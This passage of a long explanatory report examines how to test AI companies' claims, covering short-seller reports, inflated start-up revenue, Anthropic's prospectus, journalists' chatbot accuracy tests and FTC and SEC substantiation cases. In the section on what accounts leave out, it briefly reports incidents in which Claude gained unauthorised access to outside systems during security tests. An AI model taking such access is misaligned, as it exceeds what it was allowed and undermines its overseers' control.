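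The US rules date largely from the early 2000s, after investigators found emails in which analysts privately ridiculed internet shares they were recommending to the public. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, bars investment bankers from supervising analysts or setting their pay. Firms must also disclose any stake they hold in a company they cover and any recent banking work they did for it. Banks that sell shares in an initial public offering must wait ten days before publishing research on the company. The SEC requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their own views. Another SEC rule bars companies from giving analysts important information before everyone else.

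These rules limit direct pressure on analysts better than they limit the general incentive to be agreeable, because an analyst's pay can still depend on the whole bank's profits. Investors are therefore wise to give more weight to the evidence in a report, such as a survey published with its questions and sample size, than to the rating.

### Short sellers

A *short seller* borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Someone who sells at $50 and buys back at $30 keeps $20, minus the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $120, the seller loses $70. Some short sellers investigate a company, bet against it and then publish what they found.

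Short sellers have the opposite bias from a bank's analyst and don't need the company's goodwill. They interview former employees, visit offices, call the customers a company names, and look up its subsidiaries and partners in other countries' company registers. Their evidence can be excellent, but they can also profit from a false accusation if the share price falls on the day of publication and they buy back immediately. Readers should therefore check the documents they cite and ignore the tone.

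In August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research published a report on iLearningEngines, which sold AI-based training software to companies and had reported revenue of about $420 million for 2023. Much of iLearningEngines' revenue and costs involved a "technology partner" that it didn't name. Hindenburg identified the partner from company records, argued that it was related to iLearningEngines, and concluded that much of the revenue was artificial. The shares lost about half their value that day, and iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy in December.

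It is hard to see why a company with $420 million of genuine sales would collapse within four months, when it could have let its customers confirm their payments. Bankruptcy alone doesn't prove that revenue was invented, though, since an accusation can frighten lenders away from a sound business. The 2023 accounts had passed an audit before the company went public, but an audit doesn't prove that revenue is real.

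In a January 2023 report, Quintessential Capital Management alleged that Darktrace, a British company that sells AI-based security software, had inflated its sales through resellers, in some cases with no real end customer. Darktrace denied it and hired the accounting firm EY to review the claims. EY found some errors and weak controls but nothing that materially changed the accounts. In 2024, the investment firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace for about $5.3 billion.

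Darktrace chose and paid EY, so the review wasn't fully independent. The purchase is better evidence, because a buyer spending $5.3 billion has a strong reason to look for invented customers and can insist on seeing the contracts. The buyer could still have missed some, or decided that the business was worth the price without them.

### Customers who weren't customers

Short sellers can't easily bet against private companies, and few sell-side analysts cover them, so false claims by start-ups may last until someone asks the supposed customers.

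The start-up 11x sells AI agents that find potential buyers and write to them. In March 2025 Marina Temkin reported in TechCrunch (*a16z- and Benchmark-backed 11x has been claiming customers it doesn't have*) that the company had displayed the logos of businesses that weren't customers. One was ZoomInfo, which sells data to sales teams. ZoomInfo told TechCrunch that it had only run a short trial, hadn't given permission to use its logo, and had found that the product did significantly worse than its own sales staff. Airtable, whose logo 11x had also used, said it wasn't a customer either.

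A company's logo may end up on a vendor's website because the company trialled the product. But ZoomInfo's trial of 11x's product was evidence against it, and 11x presented the trial to website visitors as evidence in favour.

TechCrunch also reported that 11x counted a full year of revenue from contracts that customers could leave after three months. If 100 customers sign such contracts at $60,000 a year, the company reports annualised revenue of $6 million. If 75 of them leave after three months, the figure should fall to $1.5 million. But if the company has signed another 75 customers by then, it can still report $6 million, even though most of its original customers rejected the product. Counting how many customers who signed in a given month are still paying a year later would reveal this.

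Builder.ai, a London start-up that promised to make app-building easy with AI, had incorrect sales figures. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million shortly before it collapsed. Bloomberg later reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other for similar amounts for years. VerSe denied any wrongdoing. If two companies pay each other $10 million for services that neither needs, each reports $10 million more revenue without gaining a customer. The invoices and bank transfers would all be in place, so an analyst would also have to ask what the money bought.

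### What Anthropic's prospectus added

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first publish a *prospectus*, which describes its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so companies tend to word it more carefully than a press release. Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus, on a form called an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and trading was due to start the next day.

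Before this, outsiders had mostly seen annualised figures. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst listed the information still missing, including audited earnings, the share of revenue from the largest customers, and how much usage customers had committed to. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* expected close scrutiny of whether Anthropic was a principal or an agent, because this would determine how closely its official revenue matched the figures it had been announcing.

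Analysts can use the filing to test those older announcements. In a funding release, Anthropic (2025) gave annualised revenue of over $5 billion by August 2025. Its revenue for that quarter was $1.4 billion, or about $5.5 billion annualised. Fortune (2026) put the annualised figure for May 2026 at $47 billion, and revenue for that quarter was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion annualised. August and May are the middle months of their quarters, when a steadily growing company's monthly revenue should be close to the quarterly average, so both claims are consistent with the reported revenue. Outsiders had to wait more than a year to check the 2025 claim. Anyone who read the $5 billion as a year's revenue was badly wrong, because Anthropic took in only about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

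According to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), the filing also shows that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, 250 pay at least $10 million, and the five largest account for about a quarter of revenue. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. That figure is much more informative than a page of customer logos because it excludes companies that only have a team on a free trial. These Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Optimists see this as room to grow, but it also means that a typical large customer could stop using Anthropic without much trouble.

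Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, according to Kahn, which is less than it earned in the second quarter alone. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic can't do the same with its suppliers. Its spending commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

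Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules, so not all of its revenue reflects ordinary adoption. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times to train another one. A company has little reason to put such a figure in a press release, and Anthropic should lose this revenue if it enforces its policies.

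Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter depends on the definition. By standard accounting, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, confirming earlier reports of a profit, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. On its own adjusted measure, which leaves out pay in shares and some charitable donations, it was profitable in both quarters, and the amount rose slightly. Mills had warned readers in early October to be wary of claims about profit until the financial documents came with them.

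#### What the accounts leave out

An audit tests whether customers owed and paid the money a company reports as revenue, and whether the company recorded it in the right period and by the right method. Auditors examine the annual accounts but usually give quarterly figures a lighter review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the third-quarter results as unaudited. That quarter brought in more revenue than the first half of the year. The SEC doesn't vouch for the figures either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

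Auditors also do not test whether Claude does its job, and an income statement does not show the share of tasks it completes correctly. The prospectus does include some information about the product's failures in its section on risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that this section runs to about 94 pages and covers incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about risks to anyone other than investors.

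Revenue is some evidence that a product works, since businesses don't usually keep paying more for something useless. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence than most because the majority of it comes from tokens that customers have used, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and unused seats can't inflate that part. But customers pay for tokens even when the output is bad. If each attempt at a task costs $5, an agent that succeeds half the time costs $10 per finished task on average. A worse agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time costs $20, so the developer earns twice as much per finished task, as long as the customer keeps trying.

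Customers can misjudge the benefit, too. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and they would presumably have kept paying for it. Customers should correct some of these mistakes over time, as they compare their bills with what they got. Anthropic's customers have had little time to do this. The company's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, so more than nine-tenths of current customer spending was added within the past year.

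## How journalists test company claims

To check a claim about what a product does, reporters can test the product, find documents and data, talk to customers and staff, or ask outside experts about the company's methods. This list runs roughly from the strongest approach to the weakest.

A reporter's test is strong evidence because the company doesn't choose the questions or which answers get published. Reporters can also ask about events too recent to be in a model's training data. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that Wired asked several AI platforms about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and got some wildly inaccurate answers. But a test shows only the product's output, which is why an investor's trial purchase didn't expose Nate.

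Documents can show what happens inside a company. Employees usually write emails and contracts before anyone outside is asking questions, so they have less reason to make things look better than they are. Public data can be just as useful, as Reuters showed with Tesla's crash rates. But a leaked document may be out of date, or the leaker may have held back others that complicate the story. Publishing one can also lead to legal threats. In *$2.6 billion AI-powered robotics company hired two law firms*, Poulson describes receiving a cease-and-desist letter within about five hours of publishing a report on Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. A second law firm sent more threats, and Poulson took the report down, at least temporarily. This is one side's account, but the first firm objected that the material was confidential, which is not a denial that it was accurate.

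Customers can tell journalists whether they still use a product, and staff can explain what a metric leaves out. But a manager who bought a bad tool may not want to admit it, and a former engineer may hold a grudge or know only one team's work. Still, journalists were scrutinizing Nate in 2022, almost three years before prosecutors charged its founder.

Outside experts can spot an unfair comparison without any private data, but they can't tell whether the company invented the numbers. Finding experts with no stake in the answer also takes some effort, because so many AI specialists work for a developer, take its funding or compete with it.

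### Two tests of chatbots

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each one, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They graded the 1,600 responses by hand. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

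With 200 queries per tool, the margin of error on Perplexity's 37% is about 7 percentage points, so luck can't explain its lead over Grok 3. The choice of denominator is a bigger problem. A tool that declines 120 of 200 queries, answers 20 correctly and gets 60 wrong is wrong on 30% of all queries, which looks better than Perplexity, but on 75% of the queries it tries to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers more often.

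The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. This makes the failures embarrassing, but the test can't show how much better Google is in general because it left out any excerpt on which Google failed. The researchers acknowledge that few people use chatbots this way and that they ran each query only once, so a second run would probably give different answers. Only OpenAI and Microsoft responded, and neither addressed the findings.

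To avoid relying on a single run, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance on contested topics). Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated rules as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

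Ten weeks of daily answers show how consistently a chatbot answers the same question. But 22 questions don't represent everything people ask, so the results are better evidence about the kinds of errors chatbots make than about how common those errors are. Full Fact published its questions and model answers, so a company that disputes a grade can say exactly where it disagrees.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

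A much larger test covered the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven AI tools about 63 close races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The researchers took their prompts from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

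The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each tool answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The 13.9% figure therefore describes almost none of the products well, and a voter would do better to look up the rate for the tool they use.

NPR reported the study on 2 November along with its own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that they did so "when pushed", so the test shows that chatbots can give such advice but doesn't measure how often voters get it.

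OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is fair, since voters use the app or the website. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version, which is the right way to answer the objection. Even if Anthropic were right, dropping Claude would lower the average only to about 11%, again assuming equal numbers of questions. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the one-in-four rate is already out of date, and nobody can retest the October version.

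Two other tests that autumn produced much higher figures. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study that found problems in nearly a third of voting answers. For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. One of ChatGPT's guides included a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. The tests disagree less than their headline rates suggest:

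| Reported by | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | A voting-logistics answer that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | A voting-logistics answer wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix | A voting answer that was incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Schaul and Duncan | Failing to say which congressional district an address was in | 48% |

A voter who gets an incomplete answer can look up the rest, but one who gets the wrong deadline may miss the election. Journalists who quote any of these rates need to say which kind of failure it measures.

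### Figure AI's robots at BMW

Journalists can't easily test a product inside someone else's factory, but they can ask the customer about it. In February 2025 Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, checked this for Fortune by asking BMW. A BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, said that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at any given time. Until some time in March, the robot practised picking up metal parts and placing them on a fixture for welding outside production hours, and then it began doing the same job during live production.

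BMW wouldn't comment on the difference between the two accounts, or say whether it had one robot or several taking turns. Figure AI didn't answer Del Rey's questions. Adcock said publicly that the robots were doing real work, and at the end of March he posted a video of one on the line with the words "This isn't a test".

Figure AI gave a fuller account that November in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which reports that its Figure 02 robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts over an 11-month deployment. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reported that there were two robots. Early in 2026, BMW Group gave matching totals, called the project a successful pilot, and said the move from the laboratory to the production line had been faster than expected.

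At ten hours a shift, the robots' 1,250 hours amount to 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, so they can't have worked full daily shifts for the whole 11 months. This fits BMW's account of a slow start. The robots loaded 90,000 parts and "contributed to the production of 30,000 cars", which is three parts per car. Each loading cycle involved three parts, so they completed 30,000 cycles, one every 150 seconds on average. The job required a cycle of 84 seconds. This doesn't prove the robots were slow, because they may have spent much of the time waiting for the line, but Figure AI didn't publish the cycle times it achieved. It gave its targets for accuracy (above 99% per shift) and human interventions (none per shift), but not how often the robots met them.

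Fortune's reporting on February 2025 holds up, because one robot practising after hours is not a fleet performing end-to-end operations. But Del Rey also suggested that Figure's robot workforce "may be as much hype as reality", and readers who took that as a forecast would have underestimated the project. BMW announced a second project at the same plant in June 2026. As Torka describes it in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the newer Figure 03 will sort parts for the assembly line. BMW's decision to continue is harder to dismiss than its praise, which should be discounted somewhat because the company likes to look innovative.

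### How exaggeration gets into the news

The best-known research on how exaggeration spreads is about health reporting. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went further than the paper's, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from animal studies.

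| Type of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every release had led to the same number of stories, about 69% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims would have followed a release that already contained one. Journalists would have added the exaggeration in the remaining 31%. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters might have exaggerated exciting findings independently, but they would have had to exaggerate the same papers remarkably often to produce a gap between 81% and 18%.

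In the first study, exaggerating didn't seem to win the universities more coverage. If that finding is right, a university press office loses little by being accurate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) set out to retest it with releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer causal overstatements in releases after the first study. Press officers may have changed their habits because of that study, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other reasons.

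The problem is probably worse in AI than the health results suggest. A university's press release usually accompanies a peer-reviewed paper, so a reporter who has time can compare the two, but an AI company's announcement may be the only document available. The company also wants to impress investors and customers, so it could gain from exaggerating even if that brings no extra news coverage.

Claims can also become exaggerated when others repeat them. Nestler (2026), in *Figure 03 at BMW*, says Figure 03 had a 99% success rate over 1,250 hours at BMW. The robot used in those hours was Figure 02, and Figure AI had given 99% only as a target.

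Lack of time explains much of this. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* describes how shrinking budgets have left reporters to write more in less time, often without independently checking a release's claims. Few newsrooms employ someone who can rerun a benchmark or recalculate a crash rate. A reporter can at least look up a published score in the *Evaluation Cards* database, but an editor who has read only the company's summary may write the headline.

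Companies also control when reporters see the evidence. OpenAI's press call about the Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, came before the proof. Under an embargo, reporters get information early if they agree not to publish before a set time. This can improve coverage if they have several days and can consult outsiders. If they have two hours and can't share the material, every outlet publishes the company's version at the same time, and an outlet that waits to run its own test publishes after readers have moved on.

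A company can also choose which reporters get an interview or early access to a model. Reporters who depend on this access have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if it doesn't demand praise in return. Early access can still lead to a good test if the reporter chooses the tasks and tells readers what the company supplied.

### Benchmarks built by newsrooms

Journalists could build their own benchmarks instead of starting afresh with each announcement. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) argues for this and describes a workshop in which researchers at Northwestern University asked 23 journalists what such a benchmark should cover. They settled on six uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, converting content into other forms, researching background and checking facts.

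A general score is a poor substitute for tests like these. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it promoted the model's improved visual reasoning. The Tow Center found the model slightly better than before at working out when, where and by whom a photograph was taken, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than the older o4-mini-high at geolocation (identifying the place in a picture). A reporter who verifies war footage and switched from o4-mini-high to GPT-5 because of OpenAI's claim would have had a less accurate tool for geolocation.

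The workshop also exposed some obstacles. Newsrooms differ in what they want from a summary, many of their documents are confidential, and good testing is expensive. Publishing the test questions would let outsiders check the results, but developers could then train on them. If a newsroom kept everything secret, its readers would have to trust its score much as they now trust a company's. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the rest hidden, and replace the hidden ones regularly.

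A "fail test", as the article calls it, takes less work and checks for the mistakes a particular newsroom can't accept. An editor might give a tool 20 old court documents and check whether it invents a quotation. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 20 documents rules out only error rates above about 15%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes about 60 documents with no errors. A small fail test is therefore much more useful for rejecting a tool than for approving one.

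Newsrooms also have conflicts of interest when they judge AI companies. Some publishers license articles to AI developers and others are suing them, so a newsroom that publishes AI test results should disclose any such deal or lawsuit.

### When the sceptics exaggerate

News coverage can also exaggerate critical findings. The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could trace excerpts to their sources, but Futurism presented the result as showing that an "astounding proportion of AI search results are flat-out incorrect". The Washington Post reported that chatbots failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) was published with a summary saying that chatbots were getting basic information "wrong at rates as high as 48 percent", but a chatbot can leave out the district without telling the voter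 anything false.

So many announcements are exaggerated that a reporter who calls all of them hype will often be right, but will also miss real advances. That reporter would have dismissed Cursor's browser, which an independent developer had running within a week, and could not have told OpenAI's mistaken Erdős announcement of 2025 from the real proofs of 2026. For readers deciding whether to retrain or what to regulate, missing a real advance can do as much harm as believing in a false one.

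Reporters can make a similar mistake with old test results. The Tow Center's error rates describe tools from February 2025, and repeating them in the present tense at the end of 2026 would be as misleading as the claims they were meant to check. Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of Time, told the Tow Center's researchers that his standard reply to complaints about AI tools was "Today is the worst that the product will ever be". He is probably right over several years, but Bellingcat's result with GPT-5 shows that a new version can be worse at a particular job, so a reporter has to rerun the test before claiming that a tool has improved or got worse.

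## What evidence the law requires behind a claim

A company can refuse to show a reporter the evidence behind a claim, but US regulators can compel it to answer. Advertising law and securities law matter most. Advertising law requires a company to have evidence before making a claim to customers. Securities law penalises false or misleading statements to investors about things that would affect their decisions.

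### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The duty to have *substantiation*, meaning evidence for a factual claim before making it, comes from a 1972 FTC decision about Pfizer's advertising, which said a sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in burnt skin. The FTC decided that Pfizer needed a "reasonable basis" for such a statement before making it, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim is true, according to the FTC's opinion as quoted in *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts that the FTC thought it unfair to push customers into "an economic gamble" on whether a product works.

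The law can punish a company for a true statement about its product if the company had no good grounds for making it. The FTC (1984) explained why in a policy statement that still governs the subject. A company that makes an objective claim about its product also implies that it has good grounds for the claim, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. A vendor that guesses its support bot "resolves 80% of queries" has therefore misled its customers about its evidence, even if the guess is right.

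How much evidence is enough depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The cost factor points towards a strict standard for claims about a support bot, because the vendor can check them by counting from logs it already has. A good trial of a system that diagnoses patients is expensive, but a false claim about the system could kill someone.

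If an advertisement claims a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. The company also needs evidence for implied claims, but only for those that customers could reasonably take from the advertisement. If customers could reasonably take Intercom's old "Resolve 50%" line to mean an average, evidence from one very successful customer would not be enough.

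A company that makes a claim without the required evidence can't cure the violation by running a test afterwards. But the FTC can consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue, and it says a complaint is often inappropriate if that evidence proves the claim true. In practice, a vendor whose unsupported claim turns out to be true would probably not face a complaint.

### Puffery

The rule applies only to objective claims. A company needs no evidence for *puffery*, which is praise too vague to test, such as "the friendliest support bot you'll ever meet".

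Courts look at whether anyone could check the statement, which can be a lower bar than companies expect. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) describes a suit by investors in Upstart, which uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Upstart had said that its model had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy. Neither phrase contains a number, but the court let the suit proceed, partly because the investors alleged that the model lacked these "verifiable advantages". Someone could check the claim about credit scores, for example, by comparing how often borrowers chosen by each method defaulted.

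Christie and Manningham, who represent investors in such cases, write that in a similar suit against the home-buying company Opendoor the court "upheld the falsity" of the company's AI claims. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling was not a verdict on the claims.

The exemption for puffery has the side effect of discouraging claims that outsiders could check. Saying that a product "resolves 80% of queries" creates a legal duty to hold evidence, while saying that it "transforms your customer service" probably doesn't. A cautious lawyer who reads a draft announcement therefore has a reason to delete the number.

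### Workado

The FTC's case against Workado, a small Arizona company, shows how the rule applies to AI. Workado sold a tool marketed as able to detect whether a person or an AI model had written a text. According to the FTC's complaint, from at least November 2022 to June 2024 Workado advertised the tool as 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others. It also advertised that it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

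Students in Norway had built the model Workado used for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published all the results. Workado took the 98.3% from the academic test and did no training or testing of its own, although its customers were mostly marketers and other people writing in plain language. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

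Workado's mistake was to use a real result, 98.3%, to support a claim about a different kind of text. The contradicting results were public, so a customer who traced the model could have found them without a subpoena.

The FTC then made a smaller mistake of the same kind. Its press release of April 2025 gives 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text and quotes an official as saying that it "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% is only the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and leaves out how it did on human writing. Suppose that the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with 500 texts of each kind. The model would then flag 266 of the AI texts but only 21 of the human ones, while a coin would flag about 250 of each. That difference matters a great deal to a professor worried about accusing an honest student. The FTC was more careful in its complaint, where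 it made the coin-toss comparison for a user who wants to know whether AI-written copy would be detected. Even so, 74.5% is far below the 98% that Workado claimed.

The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, bars Workado from making any claim about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) defines this as evidence gathered objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado needs such evidence each time it makes the claim, so a good test from 2025 may not support an advertisement in 2027, because customers will by then be checking text from newer models.

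The order also lists the records that Workado must keep:

- the test data, where it came from, and why it suits the way customers use the product
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the statistical analysis, including tables of which kinds of text the tool got wrong
- any evidence that casts doubt on the claim, including customers' complaints

The FTC can demand these records with ten days' notice, but customers can't. Workado emailed them a notice drafted by the FTC, which said that Workado had claimed 98% accuracy and that the FTC "says we didn't have proof". Workado admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing, though it had charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Each violation of the 20-year order could bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

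### The FTC since Workado

Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities. Many of the recent ones concern claims made to other businesses. Most buyers of support bots and coding tools are companies, and the FTC holds sellers to the same standard of evidence for claims made to businesses as for claims made to consumers. In August 2025, for example, it sued Air AI, which had advertised that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff. According to the FTC, buyers didn't recover what they had paid. A year later, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over "Active Listening", an AI marketing service they had allegedly only pretended to offer.

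The FTC has also withdrawn one order, setting aside in December 2025 its 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, defends this as a correction of the previous administration's overreach and presents the Air AI and Workado cases as examples of the right approach. These positions are consistent because the FTC had accused Rytr of helping others to deceive, whereas it accused Air AI and Workado of making deceptive claims about their own products.

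On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands mainly concern security incidents and safeguards, but they also cover marketing materials. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

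### What companies tell investors

Securities law does not generally require a company to have evidence before it makes a claim. The SEC, or an investor who sues, has to show that a statement was false or misleading and that it was *material*, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. For most fraud charges, they must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about the truth. The vendor that guessed 80% and happened to be right has probably not defrauded its shareholders, although it has violated advertising law.

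The SEC brought its first cases over *AI washing*, or false and exaggerated statements about AI, against two investment advisers in March 2024. Delphia had claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Quinn Emanuel reports that the SEC found these statements false and misleading, and also faulted both firms for lacking procedures to catch such errors. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. An outsider can check whether a firm is the first of its kind and whether it uses AI, so "first regulated AI financial advisor" is a testable claim even if it sounds like a slogan.

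Kubient made more specific claims about KAI, its software meant to detect when bots rather than people were viewing online advertisements. In its share offering documents, the company said that KAI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that KAI had analysed no actual data and that the chief executive, Paul Roberts, had fabricated the results. It also charged Roberts with lying to Kubient's auditors. In the parallel criminal case, Roberts pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

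Investors could have questioned Kubient's 300% claim without inside information by asking what share of fraud competing products caught. Preventing 300% more fraud means preventing four times as much, so if a competing product caught more than a quarter of the fraud, KAI would have had to catch more than all of it.

Shareholders can also sue, usually in a *class action*, where a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares. Two consultancies, Cornerstone Research and CRA (2026), publish counts of AI-related class actions. Quinn Emanuel cites Cornerstone's figures for 2023 to 2025, and Cornerstone's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) adds the newest figure.

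| Counted by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 (January to June) |
| CRA | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 (January to March) |

The consultancies disagree about whether such suits rose or fell in 2025, presumably because they define "AI-related" differently, but both count many more than in 2023. Cornerstone Research counted 121 securities class actions in six months, of which 15, about one in eight, were AI-related. These suits are only accusations, and a rise could mean that companies exaggerate more, that AI shares have fallen further, or that lawyers have started looking for mentions of AI.

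### A European comparison

The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also exempts exaggeration that nobody would take literally. It lets national courts and authorities require a company to prove that a factual claim is accurate, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The directive protects consumers, and a separate one covers advertising to businesses.

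In June 2025, Italy's competition authority used its unfair-practices powers to open a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, alleging that it did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek promised better warnings, and the authority closed the case about half a year later without finding a violation. The case was quick and involved a major developer, but it was about warnings, so it doesn't show how the authority would treat a doubtful accuracy figure. Like most of the American cases, it ended in an agreement.

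### Whether existing law is enough

Companies that oppose new disclosure rules can make a tidy argument from all this:

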